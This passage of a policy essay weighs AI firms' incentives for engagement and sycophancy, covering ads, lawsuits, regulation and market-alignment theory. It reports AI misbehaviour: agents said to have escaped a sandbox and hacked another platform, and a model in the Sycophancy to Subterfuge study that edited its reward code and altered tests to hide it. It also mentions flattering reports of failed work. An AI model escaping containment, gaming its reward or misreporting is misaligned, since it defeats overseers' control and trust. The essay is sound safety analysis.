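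| Flat subscription of $20 | $19 | −$5 |
| Ads that earn 1.5 cents per message | $0.50 | $12.50 |
| Ads that earn 0.5 cents per message | −$0.50 | −$12.50 |
| Pay-per-use at 2 cents per message | $1 | $25 |

With a flat subscription, the most profitable customer keeps paying but sends few messages. But a company might accept heavier use if it stops people from cancelling. Suppose light users each bring in $19 of profit a month and stay for 10 months on average, for a total of $190. A more charming version makes them send 300 messages a month, which cuts the monthly profit to $17. The company then earns less from each user if they still stay for 10 months ($170), but more if they stay for 12 ($204).

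Business customers often pay by use, so the company earns more from every extra message and has a reason to let its model write long answers or take unnecessary steps. But these customers can see the bill, and many have started to complain. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026), one chief executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Users who pay nothing don't get a bill that shows how much time they spend.

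With advertising, heavy use is profitable only if an average message earns more than it costs, and ChatGPT may not have reached that point. After Cyber Monday, its ad revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about $2.50 per user a year, or 21 cents a month, which would cover 21 messages if each costs one cent. If OpenAI meets its projection for 2030, ads will earn about $36 per user a year, enough for roughly 300 messages a month at the same cost. OpenAI would then have a much stronger reason to encourage heavy use than it has today.

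### Advertising and the pledge about time

OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026 to adults in the United States who used ChatGPT for free or on the $8-a-month Go plan. The month before, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that no ads would appear near subjects such as health, mental health or politics. It also promised not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

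By the end of August, the annual rate was $1 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported in October that the number of advertisers had grown from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000. Even so, the business was probably well behind OpenAI's plan. The company had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, but the rates it has announced suggest a total closer to $1 billion.

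The pledge on time spent doesn't conflict with OpenAI's earlier statement that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A company can ignore the length of visits and still work hard to increase their number. Giving up time spent as a measure is also convenient for OpenAI, because return visits help its subscription and ad sales more than long conversations do.

OpenAI has done some things that fit the pledge. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has interrupted long sessions to ask whether it is a good time for a break. The reminder is gentle, since the user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful", but a company that wanted the longest possible sessions would not have added it.

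OpenAI says it now charges for most ChatGPT ad campaigns by the click or by results such as purchases. A short question about running shoes can therefore earn it more than a whole night of talk about a divorce. This system rewards OpenAI for visits from people who are about to buy something, and rewards it less for time spent than Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism might suggest. Her account still has some force because, in some countries and depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may use more than the current conversation to choose ads. A long conversation could then help it choose ads that lead to purchases days later.

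Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises. In a March update, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but it chose those measures itself. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model trained to bring in ad revenue, though OpenAI says it doesn't train ChatGPT that way. Willison pointed out a gap in the rule about answers: OpenAI's mock-up included a button for chatting with the advertiser's own bot, which could presumably say whatever the advertiser liked.

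OpenAI's ban on ads near health topics costs it more than its promise about time, because health companies spend heavily on advertising. If OpenAI keeps the ban even when its ad sales fall short of the plan, that will be decent evidence that it puts trust ahead of revenue.

OpenAI says it pursues advertising only to support its mission and widen access to AI. So far, ad revenue helps only a little with its costs. A year of it at the Cyber Monday rate would cover at most a third of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025. OpenAI's plans suggest that it intends to stay in advertising for a long time. By 2030, ads would make up more than a third of the $280 billion in revenue that The Daily Upside, citing Bloomberg, says OpenAI is forecasting.

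### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic has decided against advertising. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that advertising, once introduced, tends to expand as companies build it into their revenue targets. OpenAI's pledge covers time spent but not return visits, which the company still openly seeks, so Anthropic's objection applies to OpenAI.

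Anthropic also promoted the decision in Super Bowl commercials. Altman called the company "dishonest" and said it sold an expensive product to rich people, according to AIChief. He added that more people in Texas used ChatGPT for free than used Claude in the United States. He has a point about access, since somebody has to pay for free users.

Refusing ads costs Anthropic very little. More than 80% of its revenue comes from business clients, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. The article also cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. If that ratio held worldwide, and Claude brought in as much ad revenue per user as ChatGPT does, Anthropic would make about $440 million a year from ads. That is less than 1% of its total revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in July. Ads might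 also put off business clients who discuss confidential work with Claude.

(The $65 billion isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's $50 billion. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales, as Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains.)

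So Anthropic's refusal to run ads is weak evidence about whether it wants profit or capability. A profit-seeking company with few consumers and many corporate clients would make the same choice, and Anthropic left open the option of changing its mind. A promise to forgo ads would be much stronger evidence of a company's motives if the company had a billion users.

Anthropic's finances weaken the claim that a lab needs to keep consumers engaged to stay in the race. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's October stock market filing showed $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and at least $269 billion owed for computing power. Anthropic is racing as hard as anyone and pays for it mostly by selling useful work to businesses. Consumer engagement is one way to raise money for the race, and it was the obvious one for OpenAI, which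 already had the users.

### Developers with other owners

If engagement is mainly a way to pay for chips, companies that already have the money should care less about it. Google partly fits this prediction. In January 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis said he was surprised that OpenAI had turned to advertising so early, and said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. But Google had been placing ads in its search engine's AI-written answers since 2024, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose their ads. Neither company needed that income to stay in the race. This is some of the best evidence that AI companies seek revenue from users for reasons other than paying for research.

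Chinese companies offer a different comparison because US export controls have restricted their access to the best AI chips since 2022. Money is less useful for buying computing power there, so a company that wanted users only to pay for chips should pursue them less eagerly. Yet before the Lunar New Year in 2026, Alibaba and Tencent promised users of their chatbots cash and other rewards worth about 4 billion yuan, or more than $500 million. Both have shopping, payment or advertising businesses that could make money from chatbot users. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies can still use revenue to rent chips abroad and pay engineers.

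MiniMax, a Shanghai company, trains large models and owns the companion app Talkie. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Talkie was one of the worst apps for pressuring users to stay. According to the prospectus for MiniMax's Hong Kong stock market listing, Talkie and its Chinese version brought in about a third of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax spent more than three times its total revenue on research and development in that period. Revenue from companionship helped pay for stronger models, which fits the race account, but investors paid most of the cost and expected a return.

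DeepSeek is the hardest case for the capital-accumulation account. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer paid for its early work. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's goal was artificial general intelligence, that it had no plans to raise money and that its real shortage was chips. When its free chatbot became very popular in January 2025, DeepSeek showed no ads and sold no subscriptions. It was then building some of the world's best models with no outside investors and little apparent interest in earning money from its users. DeepSeek shows that people will join the race without pressure from investors, though one company with an unusually rich and patient owner can't refute a theory about the whole industry.

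Nonprofit and public projects are less informative about the race because none of them competes at the frontier. Switzerland's public universities released a model called Apertus in 2025, mainly for others to study and build on, and the project has no consumer business to protect. Such projects can still help show whether a model becomes sycophantic without a profit motive, and OLMo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute, did become sycophantic.

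### What would count against the accumulation account?

The capital-accumulation account seems to explain very little because it can fit anything a company might do. Its supporters could cite both OpenAI's pursuit of users in December and its retreat from consumer products in March. The race account is just as flexible once its defenders can call any product a way to pay for stronger models.

| Decision | Explanation if the company is racing | Explanation if it needs a return on capital |
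|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "code red" | It needed users to fund research | It was protecting future income |
| Closing Sora | It wanted the chips for stronger models | Sora lost money |
| Shelving adult mode | It was a distraction | The risk outweighed the likely income |
| Putting ads in ChatGPT | Ads help pay for chips | Free users should earn something |
| Anthropic's refusal of ads | It has other ways to pay for chips | Ads would earn little and might lose clients |

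A theory that would have fit either outcome gains little support from the one that occurred, and it becomes less likely if a rival theory gave that outcome a higher probability. Suppose OpenAI had a 50% chance of shelving adult mode under the accumulation account, because the profits could have gone either way, and an 80% chance under the race account. Someone who had thought the two accounts equally likely should then lower their confidence in the accumulation account from 50% to about 38% after OpenAI shelved it.

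A defender could reply that the accumulation account predicts investment wherever the expected return is highest, not ever more engagement, so it should predict a retreat when engagement stops paying. This is fair, but it requires an estimate of the return from before the company dropped the product, because inferring that a product was unprofitable from the fact that it was dropped is circular. Adult mode partly meets this standard, since investors reportedly complained about the small upside before OpenAI shelved the feature. Sora's heavy computing costs were also plain before it closed.

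Statements of motive aren't evidence against the account either. On Marx's view of competition, Altman could sincerely want to build artificial general intelligence and still have to satisfy investors. Only companies' actions can test the account, preferably the actions of companies that don't depend on investors or could safely ignore them.

Some evidence counts against this account. It implies that models should be most charming when their makers' income depends on consumers' habits, yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did worse in the test by Huang and colleagues than Grok 4.7, whose maker sells an AI companion styled as an anime girlfriend. The researchers tested models, not finished products, so the companion might have done worse. Still, together with the OLMo 3 result, this suggests that a company's source of income is a poor guide to how much its model flatters people. The account better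 explains which products companies launch, sell and close.

Stronger evidence against the profit account would be a company giving up a profitable feature that posed no legal or reputational risk, or paying for larger models after its investors had stopped expecting a return. The race account would be hard to defend if a lab took chips from its main training run for a consumer product that it didn't expect to speed up later research. None of OpenAI's decisions in 2025 and 2026 clearly fits any of these descriptions.

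The planned stock market listings could provide a better test. If a share sale raised more money than OpenAI could spend on chips, which suppliers can deliver only so fast, the company would no longer need ChatGPT's ads to pay for the race. It would then have little reason to keep good engineers working on ads if it cared only about capability, but it would probably hire more engineers for that work if it needed to earn a return for its new shareholders.

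## What do these cases mean for safety incentives?

Competition can make AI less safe by leading a company to cut its tests short so it can release a model before a rival does. It can also lead a company to train or select its models for a metric that rises even when users are being harmed without noticing. The race-to-capability models describe the problem of rushed testing. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was mostly a case of a bad metric, because the company took the time to test the update but then trusted the wrong result.

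### Why more care may not help

More time for testing can make a rushed company more likely to ship a worse product if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose a flattering update raises the share of users who return the next day from 50% to 50.5%, and the company ships whichever version has the higher return rate in an A/B test. With 10,000 users in each group, it would ship the update 76% of the time. With 100,000 users in each group, it would ship the update 99% of the time, because a larger test is less likely to miss the difference by chance.

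A company could also stop using clicks and return visits and still be reckless. Four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in California in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaping a protected environment in July and hacking into another organization's platform. According to the complaint, OpenAI discovered this only days later. A rule about engagement would not have prevented the incident, because it did not depend on anyone enjoying talking to the agents.

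A single product can be both rushed to release and designed to maximize engagement. Adam Raine killed himself at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, his parents allege that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week to launch ahead of a Google product, and that it designed the model to make users dependent. OpenAI could fix the problem with a longer test period if only the first allegation is true, but it would have to change what it trains the model to do if the second is true.

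Outsiders can probably spot haste more easily than a bad metric, because haste results in missing safety reports and shortened schedules, while a bad metric produces usage figures that look good. A company can also check for fewer risks. Georgetown Law notes that ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks its safety framework covers before a release. That category was not designed to catch everyday flattery, but removing it eliminated one point at which staff had to ask how a model influences people.

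### Would slowing down change anything?

On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for controlling the pace of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

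*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible US law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow progress at the frontier.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

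These proposals address haste and would do little about engagement. Companies shape a chatbot's manner mostly in post-training, and delaying pretraining of the next model doesn't stop them from adjusting the current one. OpenAI's suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. A company could make its chatbot much more flattering without improving this score at all.

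A limit on capability might push companies to put more effort into charm. In the earlier invented example, a firm that relied on consumer revenue divided ten units of effort into 4 for capability, 2 for charm and 4 for safety. If an agreement capped capability at 3 units, the firm's best split would be 3, 2.5 and 4.5, with more effort for both charm and safety. But if all harm fell on other people, the cap would change the firm's best split from 6, 4 and 0 to 3, 7 and 0, with all the freed effort going to charm.

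Neither of OpenAI's two principles concerns how companies compete for users. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits commercial competition with driving progress and giving people choice. Amodei (2026) is more critical, warning in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom".

Some of Amodei's ideas could still help limit engagement-maximizing design. Evaluators with the same access as employees could read A/B test results and see how much weight a company gives to users' clicks, if checking this were part of their job. Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest in it. A strict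 test for sycophancy could spread this way.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company staying near the front to set an example also encourages the others to speed up. He considers Anthropic's standards for superintelligence far too low to justify this tradeoff.

### Can a market align products with users?

An optimist might reply that we don't need a rule against flattery, because people will leave a chatbot that serves them badly. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim. In the paper's setup, a user has to choose an action, and AI models know more than she does about the facts that determine the best choice. Several companies offer her models, and each company has its own preferences about what she does, which need not match hers.

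The main condition is that some weighted mix of the companies' aims must come close to the user's. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's benefit from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be company *i*'s benefit. There must be nonnegative weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *c* such that Σ*w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* is within a small error *ε* of *u*(*a*, *y*) for every *a* and *y*.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models from rival drug companies. Each model favors treatments that work but is biased toward its own company's drugs. Averaging the companies' aims cancels these biases and leaves the doctor's aim.

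In the version closest to a chatbot market, the user tries every model and then picks the one that benefits her most. Suppose her choice leaves her clearly worse off than a perfectly aligned model would. Because a mixture of the companies' aims tracks her benefit, at least one company would also gain if she switched to an aligned model. That company could have offered one, and she would have picked it, so the original outcome can't have been an equilibrium. By this reasoning, her benefit is at most 2*ε* below what a perfectly aligned model would give her, or 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 if *ε* is 0.05.

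Flattery can break the condition because chatbot companies may all share the same bias. Drug companies want doctors to prescribe different drugs, so their biases can offset each other. But if every chatbot company gains when people chat more, no mixture of their aims removes that bias. Suppose an honest answer is worth 0.8 to the user and 0.7 to each company, while a flattering one is worth 0.6 to the user and 0.9 to each company. No company would gain by offering the honest answer, so none would offer it.

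The result changes if companies are only taking users from one another. Each company then wants the user to use its own product, and these competing aims can cancel out, as the drug companies' aims do. The coordination-failure account calls this situation a trap, but the theorem predicts a good outcome. They differ because the account assumes that teasers and flattery win users over, while the theorem assumes that the user chooses whatever is best for her.

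Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models can come close to a person's aims. In one experiment, they wrote a prompt to stand in for a person and had a language model rephrase it 100 times to create imperfect copies. They then collected judgments on 1,000 ethical scenarios using the original and each copy. A mixture of the copies' judgments matched the original's much better than any single copy's did. Mixtures of real models' answers to opinion polls also matched people's answers better than individual models' answers did.

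These results support the condition when models err in different directions. Rephrasing a prompt produces scattered errors, which tend to cancel out. Sycophancy looks more like a shared error, since the 11 leading models Cheng and colleagues tested often sided too readily with their users.

The theorem's other assumption, that the user knows how much each model really benefits her, is a bigger problem. Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that flattery changes how people judge the product. When users choose by how good an answer seems, companies compete to give the answers that seem best. In the example above, if the honest answer seems worth 0.75 and the flattering one 0.85, the user chooses the flattering one.

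Another of Collina and colleagues' results allows for a user who sometimes picks a worse action by mistake. But it assumes that she estimates her options accurately, so a product that distorted her estimates would still cause her trouble. It also assumes that the models stay the same long enough for her to compare them, and GPT-4o changed twice within a week in April 2025.

### One chatbot for everyone, or one each

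*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users who want different things. It compares a market where each company can give each user a different model with one where each company must offer everyone the same model.

With personalized models, the result depends on a condition called Weak Market Alignment. Each company's interests must divide into parts, one for each user, and some mixture of the companies' parts for a given user must come close to what that user wants. If this condition holds, each user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that had only the information all the companies have. These guarantees still hold if a new user with unusual preferences joins the market.

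The same condition is not enough when a company offers one model to all its users. The company may withhold information from everyone because a few users would use it in a way the company dislikes. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which nobody learns anything useful. To rule this out, they need a stricter condition, that some companies' interests are mixtures of their users' interests, and further assumptions about the conversations. They tested both conditions on survey data, treating demographic groups as the users, and the errors were about 40% larger for the stricter one.

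On this theory, a chatbot that remembers people should serve them better. The experiments by Williams and colleagues cast doubt on this because their chatbot learned to treat its few vulnerable users worse than others. Personalization gives people more of what they choose, which helps those who judge a chatbot well but exposes others to harm. Memory also makes a chatbot harder to leave, whereas users in the theory can freely compare every company's model.

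Business customers more closely resemble the user in the theorem. A firm that wants software to reconcile its accounts can try several models on last year's records, count the mistakes, and sign a contract for the most accurate one. This is a good reason to expect AI companies with business clients to care about accuracy, and it is an advantage of selling finished work.

The pressure is weaker where nobody checks the answers. An employee who asks the same assistant whether her strategy memo is convincing may prefer praise, and her employer has no correct answer to compare the assistant's reply with. A business that pays for accurate accounts therefore won't necessarily get frank advice. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, yet its Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than Grok 4.7 in Huang and colleagues' test.

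### Promises and lawsuits

OpenAI's promise to let behavior problems block a launch is the most direct safeguard against a bad metric, because it lets staff overrule a good A/B test result. But the promise is voluntary, and Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

Courts could force a company to do more. *Raine* was an early case, and many others have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026. The campaign group Tech Justice Law had already filed a dozen with other lawyers in California, where the courts have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding. In three of the new cases, Tech Justice Law (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence, including one over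 the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another suit, in which a man says that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

Eight of the October complaints came from state attorneys general. They mainly allege that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe, especially to parents. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependence. They also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing, and Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June.

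Oregon followed on November 17. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state wants stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion. That is about two weeks of OpenAI's revenue at its late November rate, so one such award would not threaten the company. But it is nearly $500 per Oregon resident, and if every state won as much per resident, the total would be around $160 billion, or more than three years of revenue at that rate.

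These cases could still leave OpenAI's training methods unchanged. A company can answer a charge of misrepresentation by changing its claims about the product, and many of the other charges by adding protections for people in crisis. When the eight states sued, OpenAI pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. None of these measures changes the reward signal for ordinary conversations with adults.

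Plaintiffs must also prove that the chatbot caused a particular injury. In its response to *Raine*, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Someone whom flattery has made a little less willing to apologize to a friend has no case, though that kind of harm may affect far more people.

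Lawsuits may do the most good by uncovering documents. Georgetown Law listed questions OpenAI had not answered, such as who authorized the April update and which measures the company uses to decide on a release. A plaintiff can demand sworn answers to these questions.

### What the rules cover

California and New York have passed the best-known laws on companion chatbots. Both laws deal mainly with warnings and suicide.

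| Measure | Status | What it requires or asks for | Does it reach metrics or training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | A plan for responding to signs of suicide risk, and reminders that the companion is not human | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A suicide plan, disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and extra protections for minors | No |
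| California's AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Limits on companion chatbots for children | Yes, for children |
| GUARD Act | Introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 | Age checks and a ban on AI companions for minors | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 | A federal right to sue over defective AI products | Only through the threat of damages |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | Information on how seven companies test companions and profit from engagement | It asks about them but can't change them |
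| Attorneys general's letter | Sent in December 2025, not binding | Tests and audits for sycophancy | Yes, if companies agree |
| State suits against OpenAI | Filed between June and November 2026, no final rulings | Damages, penalties and stronger safeguards | Possibly, through court orders |

New York's law requires companies to remind users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI. California requires the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows are minors, and it must also tell them to take a break. Character.AI's users averaged two hours a day in 2026, so a typical user would not see the three-hour reminder even if they spent all that time in one sitting. Allan Brooks, who talked to ChatGPT for about 14 hours a day, would have seen several, but he already knew he was talking to a machine and believed what it told him anyway.

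An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. They kept a right for injured users to sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which may make companies take the remaining rules seriously.

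AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritize validating them over accuracy or their safety, or engagement over its own safeguards. It described what went wrong with GPT-4o much more closely than SB 243 did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought its restrictions were so broad that they might keep minors from using such products at all. His objection shows how hard such a rule is to write, since almost any chatbot could foreseeably flatter a child at some point.

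Forty-two attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", in the most direct official attempt to deal with the engagement measure itself. They asked for tests before release, independent audits, and the separation of safety decisions from revenue decisions. The letter isn't binding, but the attorneys general who signed it can later sue.

In its inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission asks companies some of the best questions, including how they measure harm before and after releasing an AI companion. It is using its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the companies must answer but don't have to change anything.

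### What each explanation would have us do

People who think companies race to be first tend to favor agreements between labs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an agreement that slowed every team equally would let them be careful without falling behind. OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, and that it described the pause as having "a real competitive cost".

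Labs could also agree to give up teasers and flattery, but companies that jointly decide what not to offer customers may violate antitrust law. An agreement among the largest labs also wouldn't bind companion apps such as PolyBuzz.

The coordination-failure account therefore supports design rules that legally bind every company. Such rules can easily target the wrong metric. A ban on optimizing for time spent would not have stopped the April update, which did well on a different metric, return visits. A rule requiring companies to test every release for sycophancy in long conversations, and to let outsiders repeat the tests, would be harder to evade. Companies would still learn to do well on the tests, so the testers would have to keep changing them.

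If the cause is pressure to earn a return on investment, the remedy is to make harm expensive or to remove the income that comes from habitual use. Liability makes harm expensive. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave existing liability intact, so that a company that follows the rules can still be held responsible for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone is not enough.

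Both also want states to be able to pass stricter rules on frontier AI than Congress does. Mowshowitz is more willing to let federal law override the states on subjects such as child safety. That could be a bad trade for people who worry about engagement, because states have written most of the rules on companion chatbots and justify many of them as protection for children.

Limits on advertising would weaken one reason AI companies have to seek more visits. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue, so a limit would cost the company less now than later. But OpenAI would still benefit from bringing people back because it sells subscriptions, and companion apps charge their users directly.

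Nonprofit control has not reliably prevented sycophancy. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI when it launched the April update, although investors had already put in billions of dollars. OLMo 3 also became sycophantic, even though a nonprofit built it. An owner that doesn't need a financial return could refuse to launch a profitable AI companion, but its engineers might still train a flattering model.

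The most promising remedy for a bad measure is to give the people who test a model's behavior the power to stop a launch, and to let someone outside the company check that they can use that power. This would help whether the company wanted money, wanted to be first or was copying its rivals. It would not help much against haste unless the testers also had enough time.

### Is flattery an early warning?

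Some researchers see sycophancy as a mild form of a more dangerous problem. Georgetown Law describes the GPT-4o update as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. A chatbot that gets thumbs-up ratings by flattering people resembles an AI system doing research that gets good reviews by hiding failed experiments.

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested the connection in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on tasks it could game, first by flattering a user's political views and later by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also changed the tests to avoid being caught. A model without this training never edited the reward code in 100,000 attempts.

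This is evidence that gaming one reward can make a model more likely to game another, but the effect was rare, at about one attempt in 700. The researchers also ordered the tasks so that each prepared the model for the next, and ordinary chatbots don't go through such a sequence. When they retrained the model not to flatter or to game the other early tasks, it tampered with its reward less often but did not stop. A company that trained its chatbot not to flatter therefore could not assume that it had also eliminated worse behavior.

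A small model that became sycophantic by imitating a larger model's answers has not learned to look for weaknesses in how it is graded. Some dangers also come from too much obedience rather than from loss of control. Georgetown Law warns that a sycophantic agent might be so loyal that it breaks the law to get its user what they want.

Flattery could matter more as models take on work that people can't easily check. OpenAI's first proposed limit depends on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that monitoring relies partly on the models' own reports. If an agent reported on a week of its research the way Williams and colleagues' chatbot reported on failed bookings, its supervisors would probably be pleased with the reports, but the agent would be much harder to supervise.

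Flattery in AI products is a better warning about how companies make decisions than about how models behave. In April 2025, OpenAI trusted favorable metrics over its testers' doubts and released an update that flattered users. A company that does this could make the same mistake with benchmark scores when the model is dangerous. OpenAI could undo the update quickly because users noticed the flattery, but a model that a lab uses only for its own research has no public users to notice problems. A low sycophancy score also would not show whether the lab's agents stay inside the computing environment they were assigned.
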